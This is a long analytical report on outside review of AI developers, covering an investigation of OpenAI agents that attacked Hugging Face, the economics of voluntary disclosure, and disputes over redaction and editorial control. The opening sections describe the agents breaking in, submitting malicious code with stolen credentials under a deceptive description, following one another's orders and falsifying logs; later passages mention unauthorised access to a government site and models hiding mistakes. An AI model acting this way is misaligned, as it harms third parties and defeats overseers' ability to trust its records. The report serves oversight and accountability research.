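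The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, as saying that the break-in at OpenAI was probably more important for judging the incident's severity and whether the company was fixing the problem. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months in less depth. The investigators did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it.

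### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 entries from the agents' main message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, then all 1.2 million of the board's entries late on the final day. In their first report, on 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

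Two days later they sent OpenAI a list of the broader data they wanted, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need much more time to gather everything. It also invited them back on 5 and 6 August to ask how it had assembled the existing data.

The investigators used this second visit to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agents that wrote only three of those. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, and that search missed most of the agents' activity.

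In their second report, on 7 August, the investigators warned that they might have missed important events. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages on the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August.

This time OpenAI used a simple rule, similar to one the investigators had proposed. It handed over every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that came from the two models known to be involved and contained the message board's address. That produced 1,196 transcripts, or about 1,300 with the earlier ones. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators matched 99 to an agent in the data, although a few of the matches were only probable. They concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but one miss in 100 supports a figure of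 about 95% and not much more. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the investigators estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

From the extra transcripts, the investigators also learned on their third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was part of an agent's name. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. The agent with that name had usually given other agents hundreds of assignments. Only on this visit did the investigators learn that agents had falsified small parts of the logs in about 7% of the transcripts.

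The investigators could measure the gaps in the transcripts by comparing them with the message board, which contained traces of agents whose transcripts were missing. If OpenAI had provided only the selected transcripts, the investigators could not have made this comparison.

### Too much to read

The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off the hacking filters that had interfered with their analysis.

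They needed all this because most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens each. A person reading 250 words a minute would take about 50 hours to read a million tokens, and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of only that length.

The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. Sol was an awkward choice because it also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. For example, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The Indian Express quotes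 Wijk as saying the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

Mother Jones cites this reliance on AI as a reason to consider the study incomplete. Wijk and colleagues largely agree, but say they could not have done a similar investigation without AI in the time available. They did not catch Sol lying, but are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

The problem is worse for motives than for message counts. The investigators concluded that the agents mostly wanted to understand the scoring, whereas early accounts said they wanted to steal the test's answers. When Sol classified 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour, it judged that about 60% were mainly interested in the scoring and about 30% in solutions or other agents' logs. The investigators say the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the classifications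 carefully. Their conclusion also draws on passages they read themselves, but it is still less certain than the size of the swarm.

### The model they could not query

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. The investigators could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and had also cut off its own researchers' access.

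This was a reasonable way to contain a model that had just attacked another company. But it meant the investigators could not put HPIM in a similar situation to see whether it would do the same thing again, or something worse. If OpenAI has kept the encrypted copy, a later investigation could still run that test.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask the company for data. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. OpenAI supplied 20 exact times, which they used to check the method.

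### What OpenAI could redact

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR and Redwood exchanged drafts with OpenAI until 24 August, and OpenAI also commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone.

The private version of the report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Readers of the public version cannot check whether these paraphrases are fair.

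According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. This gave readers more assurance than METR and Redwood could offer in October after their separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system. But the statement covers only what mattered to the investigators' conclusions, which were limited by the agreed questions. For example, OpenAI redacted some details of how HPIM was trained and used, and the investigators mark that redaction. The missing details may matter little for reconstructing the week of the attack, but they could matter a great deal for explaining why the model behaved as it did.

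Some redactions also prevent readers from checking the investigators' figures. When an agent's working environment restarted, part of the agent's record disappeared. By one calculation, 7.5% of the agents' activity on the board was lost this way, but the investigators believed this was too high and settled on 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the investigators' reasons for choosing the lower figure.

### The wish to be invited back

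In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest that outside reviewers seldom discuss. METR needs good relationships with AI companies to do its work. While drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, the investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

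The investigators deserve credit for the admission, but readers cannot tell which passages it applies to. What they admitted probably affected the wording and emphasis more than the facts, since they could soften a sentence without making it false.

The investigators' conduct is some reassurance. They told OpenAI twice that the data was inadequate, and both times it invited them back. They had little leverage beyond insisting on describing the gaps in public, and they could not have forced OpenAI to release more data. It may have done so partly to avoid a report that they had seen less than a third of the relevant activity.

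### The comparison with air accidents

The lawyers Arnold and Llerena objected to this dependence on OpenAI. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the attack did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an AI incident the way the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a plane crash, and they want Congress to create one. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records.

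Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, makes a similar comparison in The Indian Express. Outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also protect their intellectual property, and she sees no reason why AI should be different. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it learned to better support future investigations.

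The critics are right about who was in control, but air-accident investigators also withhold some evidence from the public. US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, although it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The important difference is that the NTSB decides which parts are relevant, whereas OpenAI decided how many excerpts of the agents' reasoning the public could read.

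Voluntary access did have the advantage of speed. The investigators published on 26 August, 44 days after the period they studied, while the NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major investigation.

### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR had proposed a much more thorough kind of investigation the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to record incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

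| Access METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, used mainly for analysis; none to HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
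| Ability to search the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
| For a still deeper inquiry, ablation tests | None |

In an ablation test, researchers remove part of a model's training data and see how its behaviour changes. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another so readily. To test this, investigators could search the training records for the collaboration examples, retrain a copy of the model without them from an earlier checkpoint, and give both versions the same impossible tasks. If the retrained copy engaged much less with other agents, the collaboration training would be a likely cause. Retraining a frontier model would be expensive, and results from a smaller, cheaper model might not apply to HPIM.

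METR also wants investigators to judge whether a developer's planned fixes address the causes. In May, it documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, so OpenAI may not be the only company that needs such a check. The November agreement gives METR records from one large training run at OpenAI, but those records will help explain the July attack only if that run is connected to HPIM.

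## Why developers withhold information

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could estimate how many transcripts they were missing because the agents had left traces on a message board. Outsiders seldom have a second source like this to check against. When a developer publishes no result for a dangerous-capability test, outsiders have to guess whether it never ran the test, got a bad result, or had some other reason not to publish.

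### What silence should reveal

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller cannot gain by hiding what it knows about its product. Suppose AI developers' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers, investors and officials assume each silent developer has the average quality of all the silent ones. If everyone stayed silent, each would be rated 50, so those above 50 would do better by publishing. The remaining silent developers would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing.

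If AI companies disclosed information voluntarily in this way, legislators would hardly need to require it. But the argument assumes that publishing has no downside for the company, that the audience can verify what the company publishes, and that the audience knows the company has the data. None of these can safely be assumed for frontier AI.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when publishing harms a company, companies below a certain quality stay silent. Suppose developers' quality is spread evenly upward from 0, and publishing sets a developer back by the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because rivals learn something useful. Let s be the quality at which a developer does equally well by publishing or staying silent. It gets s − 10 if it publishes and s/2, the average quality of everyone below s, if it stays silent. These are equal when s = 20, so developers below 20 stay silent. The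 audience credits them all with 10, which overrates those below 10.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that a cost does not always have this effect. In its model, full disclosure remains possible if the cost never exceeds the value of what a firm could disclose. For example, if publishing cost each developer a tenth of its own quality instead of a flat 10 points, even weak developers would gain by publishing. The cost of revealing trade secrets could work this way if weaker developers have fewer secrets to lose. But if the cost is mostly legal risk, the developers with the worst results probably face the highest cost.

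Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, examined what happens when the audience is unsure whether a firm has any data. Suppose the audience thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has none. Out of 100 developers, 50 have no data, and their average quality is 50. Of the 50 that have data, s/2 are below the cut-off s and stay silent, and their average quality is s/2. At the cut-off, a developer's own quality equals the credit it would get for silence:

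s = (50 × 50 + s/2 × s/2) / (50 + s/2)

The cut-off is about 41. Developers that have data but a quality below 41 therefore stay silent, and the audience credits them with a quality of 41, although their average is about 21. If the audience thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has no data, the cut-off falls to about 24. Adding a disclosure cost raises it again. With the same 10% chance and a disclosure cost of 10 points, the combined equation in Bertomeu and colleagues' paper gives a cut-off of about 35.

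The remaining assumption, that the audience can verify a disclosure, also fails. If nobody can check a claim, a developer with a quality of 15 can claim 90, so a sensible audience ignores all such claims. Most AI disclosures are only partly verifiable. A system card may report a real score without mentioning that it came from the worst of five runs, and a company's promises may be too vague for anyone to tell whether it kept them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development.

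Bertomeu and colleagues treat having no data as a special case of cost, in which disclosure is infinitely costly. The same reasoning applies to a firm that has data but may not publish it. Suppose half of all developers are legally barred from publishing and outsiders cannot tell which ones. The others can then stay silent if they score below 41, just as they could if half of all developers had no data. A good reason for secrecy therefore also protects companies that lack it, unless outsiders can find out which companies have it.

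### Trade secrets

Trade secrets are the reason developers give most often. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators' findings could reveal such secrets. The concern is plausible, because rivals could learn a great deal from how much computing power and data a company used at each stage of training. Some companies have stopped publishing such figures. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2024 but gave no figure the following year. They suggest that companies that invest heavily in computing may come to see it as a competitive advantage.

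IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for later training and experiments. So a company can publish these figures without obvious harm. But Granite is a small model, and IBM probably had much less to lose than a frontier developer with a secret training method.

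Trade secrets are a much weaker reason to withhold information from a reviewer who has promised confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. A potential acquirer may even be a competitor. If a company can show a competitor its accounts and contracts under strict terms, it can probably show a non-profit evaluator a training log.

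Confidentiality can also cover more than technology. In the 2024 open letter, current and former employees of AI companies said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns, Computer Weekly reported. They said whistleblower laws did not help much because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated. California has since extended protection to some safety staff, but a company can still treat an embarrassing finding as a trade secret until someone challenges it.

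### Leaks through evaluators

Companies also worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

A promise of confidentiality does not fully protect a company's training methods, because a reviewer who has seen one cannot forget it, and the company would struggle to prove that the reviewer had passed it on. Some reviewers do move to industry. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025, after his team had finalised its scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction.

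But developers run the same risk of leaks with their own engineers, who know far more than a visiting evaluator and can leave for a rival. The proposed restrictions would have drawbacks too. METR's pilot review in 2026 covered four companies, and because there are few experienced evaluators, a ban on working for two companies at once would make such comparisons harder. Employees may also be less frank when a colleague is listening. The risk of leaks is a good reason to vet evaluators and keep documents on the company's premises, but not to withhold a safety result from evaluators the company has already vetted.

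### Dangerous findings

A detailed record of how a model helped design a pathogen, or broke into a network, could help someone do it again. In its reply to the 2024 letter, OpenAI also said that disclosing its technology could help countries trying to overtake the United States in AI.

Security is the best reason for keeping some evaluation data from the public, but it justifies withholding less than companies sometimes imply. Test methods and transcripts could help an attacker. The success rate, the number of attempts and the fact that a test took place would help much less, though criminals might use a high score to choose a model. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft. These included Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. So even a description of security measures can be general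 enough to publish.

A government reviewer with security clearance is often the right person to see a dangerous finding. The remaining concern is that each extra copy could be stolen. A developer can reduce that risk by letting a few cleared people read the material at its offices.

### Legal liability

Publishing evidence of a risk can help people sue the company if the risk causes harm. Wan and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why companies publish less about risks than about capabilities. Copyright lawsuits are a more immediate danger. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and Wan and colleagues believe that such lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. The missing training-content summaries in Europe are consistent with this view. The settlement was 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation of its frontier AI law,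 so a company that compared only those two amounts would withhold the information and risk the fine.

Avoiding liability is the weakest of these reasons for keeping information from the public. Trade-secret protection rewards invention, but a company that hides evidence of harm to avoid a lawsuit leaves the victims to bear the losses.

The risk of lawsuits gives developers some reason to withhold information even from discreet reviewers. A confidentiality agreement generally doesn't override a court order, so a plaintiff's lawyer could demand an evaluator's report. In American lawsuits, however, plaintiffs can usually demand the company's own test records as well, so showing those records to a reviewer adds little legal risk. The reviewer's written conclusions could add more, especially if the reviewer writes that the company knew about a danger and released the model anyway. Legal advice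 is different, because a company can lose the right to keep it private by sharing it.

### Cost and speed

Preparing a disclosure takes staff time, and companies that release models every few months have little to spare. One company that declined to take part in Stanford CRFM's 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index* told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy. Another said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and a third said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses. The third reason is odd, because the three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses. The index reports that the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models, such as data and computing power.

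Time is a more serious concern than the cost of writing a report, which is unlikely to be decisive for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Time matters particularly after an incident, when early findings may be wrong. After OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian government health statistics website without authorisation, the company said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the affected agencies a detailed account, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). It apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

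Companies sometimes withhold information because they have no procedure for disclosing it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of worrying behavior by its models over the previous six months, such as inventing data or hiding mistakes. It admitted that without a system its disclosures had been occasional and too rare, according to The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей*. The company promised to report future cases even when their significance was unclear. This explanation is more persuasive than most of the others because OpenAI had little to gain from admitting it.

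Reviewers can work with drafts and raw records, which do not need the checking and polishing that a public document does. Lack of time may therefore justify publishing a few weeks late, but not making a regulator or evaluator wait as long as the public.

### Government instructions

A government may also ask a developer to withhold information, as the White House reportedly did in September when it wanted American testers to see new models before British ones. Trump's June order made the government's benchmarking process classified, so a developer may learn something important about its own model from those tests and be unable to publish it.

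A government's request to withhold information, unlike a concern about trade secrets, can apply to reviewers as much as to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute had handled unreleased models for years, so doubts about its discretion are unlikely to explain the American request, which seems to have been for a delay and not a permanent ban. The developer may have no real choice, but it could at least disclose that it is withholding something because a government asked it to. Otherwise outsiders cannot tell it apart from a company that prefers to keep quiet, and other companies can take advantage of the same ambiguity.

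### Missing and late safety reports

At a White House meeting in July 2023, several leading companies promised to publish a safety report with every major model that surpassed the state of the art. Two years later, xAI released Grok 4 without one, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's xAI's newest model, Grok 4*. xAI had not joined the White House promise, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it had committed to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, a competitor, called the omission "reckless" and complained that nobody outside xAI could tell which tests it had run or whether the results called for extra safeguards.

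Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He said it had run tests of dangerous capabilities but did not give the results. By the economists' argument, this made xAI's silence look worse, because outsiders who believed him could no longer attribute it to a lack of data. They still couldn't tell whether xAI was hiding a bad result or just had not bothered to write a report. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 review found only a little more detail about xAI's tests of Grok 4.1.

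Fortune reported that Google and OpenAI released models in 2025 before publishing the accompanying system cards. Even if a late report is thorough, people use the model in the meantime without knowing its weaknesses. A large American developer that repeats these delays now risks a fine under California's law.

Reports are much scarcer in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31, only nine of which were available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis did not count general claims that a company had tested a model. Chinese law does not require companies to assess or report risks based on a model's capabilities, so most had no legal reason to publish.

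The 3.6% figure is a share of releases, so a minor variant counts as much as a flagship model, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. It also acknowledged that the companies might have run tests privately. Without knowing how many did, outsiders have little reason to treat any one company's silence as a sign of poor results, so a company with a poor result can go unnoticed among those that never tested.

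### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It scores a company out of 100, with one point for each listed kind of information the company makes public about its main model, from the pay of the workers who create training data to the company's whistleblower policy.

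| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own searches for six |

Part of the fall in the average score, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, comes from a harder test. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made many of the others stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the change in criteria when it reports the fall. The published averages do not show how many of the 17 points are due to that change.

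There are firmer signs that companies became less open. Fourteen companies wrote reports for the index in 2024 and only seven did in 2025, although the researchers asked more companies. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from that year's reports, in which each company published new information on 16.6 questions on average. Some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, as AI21 Labs did with its compute figure. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29, while OpenAI's fell by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. All of these companies faced the new questions, so the harder test alone cannot explain why Meta lost so much more than Amazon.

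The low scores are in the areas where reviewers most need information. Companies earned an average of 26% of the points for compute, and only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much they had used in the final training run. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on compute. The companies whose models probably took the most compute, going by Epoch AI's estimates, said the least about it. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if companies publish what helps them sell.

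Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the bottom but see little reason to aim for the top. If so, the audience's scepticism pushes large companies towards average openness but no further. The wide gap between companies facing similar pressures also suggests that managers have a good deal of choice over how much to disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14 each.

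The index measures only public disclosure, so a company could score badly and still be open with regulators. In mid-October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 scores as the latest, so the index cannot yet show whether California's law or the EU's enforcement powers have had any effect.

### Can a duty to report discourage testing?

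If the law requires developers to disclose their test results but not to run the tests, a developer that expects bad results may prefer not to test, since it would then have no results to disclose.

The earlier model shows how this could happen. Suppose again that half of all developers have data and that publishing is voluntary and free. A developer that has not tested its AI model gets credit for a quality of 41. One that tests publishes only results above 41, so it gets credit for 41 when the result is lower and about 71 on average when it is higher. Its overall average is about 59, so testing gains it about 17 points because it can hide a bad result.

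If the law made every developer publish every result, and they all obeyed, the audience would know that a silent developer had no data and would credit its untested model with the average, 50. A developer that tested would also get 50 on average, because it would have to publish the bad results along with the good ones. Testing would therefore earn no extra credit on average, and even a small cost could deter a company from doing it. If a bad result also obliged the company to add safeguards or delay a release, the company would expect to lose by testing.

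This argument is only theoretical, and it leaves out the other reasons companies test. They need to know what a model can do in order to sell it, they want to find faults before customers do, and an accident would hurt them far more than a poor score. The argument also depends on the audience being naive about untested models. If officials and customers suspected that a company had avoided testing because it feared the result, they would credit it with less than 50, and testing would be worthwhile again. The incentive not to test is probably weakest for ordinary capabilities and strongest for rare dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where a good result would not help sales and a bad one could delay a release.

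The wording of the law affects how easily developers can avoid disclosure by not running tests. The EU requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, so a provider cannot excuse a lack of results by saying it never ran the tests. California leaves more room for avoidance, because a company has to summarise only the internal-use assessments it has made, and it chooses which tests to commit to in its own framework.

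A duty to test does not determine how hard a company tries to elicit a model's best performance. If weak elicitation produces a low score, the developer may not know that the model could do much better, so it has no higher score to withhold from a reviewer who asks for every result.

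## How disputes arise during a review

Disputes begin when a reviewer asks for something specific, or wants to publish it, and the developer objects. They may disagree about whether the material is relevant or confidential, whether the reviewer has all of it, what the reviewer may publish, which employees may talk to the reviewer, or whether the law permits the demand.

Who can settle a dispute depends largely on its subject, and the two sides often describe the same dispute differently. In December, Apollo's head of research complained about the limited scope of its assessment, while OpenAI's research chief described a first stage that Apollo could ask to extend. When OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, it said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them attributed their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

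### Relevance

In reviews by agreement, the two sides mostly argue about relevance before the work starts, when they settle its scope. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI, but OpenAI agreed to open the records of only one training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed employees, who saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and scope during his last week at the company. Balesni asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, since Altman had already promised employee-like access.

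Some narrowing of scope is sensible, because six people can't review a whole company in four months. But the company chooses which part they review, and it has a better idea than they do of where its problems are. METR could have turned the work down, but then it would have seen nothing.

When the European Commission demands documents, a company that considers them irrelevant can go to court. In the leading case, which comes from competition law, the Commission was investigating how Facebook used data and in 2020 ordered the company to hand over internal documents containing certain search terms. Facebook objected that phrases such as "big question" and "not good for us" would bring in many irrelevant documents, including some with employees' medical details.

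In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20, 2023), the EU's General Court rejected Meta's challenge to a Commission request for documents. The court held that a request is necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose, when making it, that the information would help determine whether the suspected infringement took place. The Commission does not have to know what a document contains before asking for it. The court also judged the search terms one by one, so Meta could not defeat the whole list by arguing that it was too broad overall. Meta appealed this first-instance judgment.

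Article 78 of the AI Act similarly limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary. If the courts apply the same test, the Commission could probably demand every transcript from a given week that contains the address of the message board OpenAI's agents used, since it could reasonably suppose that those transcripts would show what the agents did. A demand for every transcript the company had ever produced would be much harder to defend.

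### Completeness

A reviewer can dispute whether records are complete only if something suggests that some are missing. METR and Redwood could compare OpenAI's transcripts with the message board. Without such a clue, a reviewer may accept incomplete records without dispute.

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp shows that an omission can go undetected for years even when a regulator has the power to punish it. In 2014 Facebook told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission looked again after WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. It concluded that matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million. An AI developer that leaves out a bad test run may never have to announce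 anything that would expose the omission.

Under the AI Act, the Commission decides whether an answer is complete, and a company can contest a fine in court. In a review by agreement, nobody has the authority to decide whether an answer is complete. The evaluator's main leverage is to tell readers that the data was inadequate, as METR and Redwood were prepared to do.

### Confidentiality

In American law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method can easily qualify, and a test result might too if competitors could profit from it. Someone with knowledge of AI companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that the information companies consider their most important intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk. For example, evaluators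 read a model's raw reasoning to find out whether the model is deceiving its users, but a rival could use that reasoning to train a competing model.

Contracts may protect much more than trade secrets. Transluce says OpenAI can request the redaction of "intellectual property and other non-public information" from its report. OpenAI has not published most of what Transluce will see, so this wording could cover nearly all the evidence. OpenAI would not have to show that publishing a passage would harm it. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it has no right to have a neutral party check whether a passage was sensitive.

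In the EU, confidentiality limits what the Commission may do with a document but does not generally entitle a company to withhold it. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. EU competition law makes an exception for a company's correspondence with outside lawyers about its legal defence, but in 2010 the EU's highest court refused to extend this protection to in-house lawyers. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, a developer could not withhold a warning about a model just by having its in-house lawyers write it as legal advice.

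The Meta case also produced a practical way to handle sensitive documents. In October 2020 the president of the General Court ordered a virtual data room, a secure online space where a few Commission officials could examine documents containing sensitive personal details with Meta's lawyers present. The officials could add a document to the case file only after this examination. If the two sides still disagreed, a director in the Commission's competition department would decide. The director was not neutral either, but Meta could still challenge the Commission in court.

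### Control over publication

In September Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that the companies took a different position in private negotiations.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, one of these people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Reuters does not explain what changed.

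Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, so it may have fitted some. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But with new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the reviewers learned how its models operate and the two sides got to know each other.

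That exception could matter a great deal, because new firms have the least experience of resisting a company's objections. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's contributions directly. Reuters does not report whether Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm. If it does, Anthropic can block the report of an evaluation it is paying for. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. Anthropic says that funding for outside evaluations should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

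OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Redaction is a weaker power than approval, but it can still prevent readers from checking a report. If an evaluator reached 20 conclusions and 12 of them rested on confidential evidence, OpenAI could leave all 20 in the report but remove the evidence for those 12, which readers would then have to take on trust.

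The summary of METR and Redwood's monitoring review came out nine days after the Reuters article, and METR and Redwood could not describe the redactions in it. But they may have agreed to the review's terms well before October, so the summary does not show that OpenAI broke its word.

Reuters also saw a contract, already in use at an AI company, that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with. But an evaluator's report, unlike the work of a firm that installs servers, is supposed to help the public judge the company.

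The companies later conceded some of this control. OpenAI's November agreement with Transluce gives the evaluator editorial control over its report, within the limits on redactions and unreleased models. By 16 October, Anthropic had given METR what Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* calls employee-level access. In comments the magazine published, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said six embedded researchers could not audit a frontier developer. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had already signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

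Even an evaluator with full editorial control may hold back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote that the risk of deterring future invitations had affected their judgement. More money would only partly solve this problem. CNBC reports that METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It can therefore work without payment from developers, but it still needs their permission to see the models.

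### Who may speak to the reviewer

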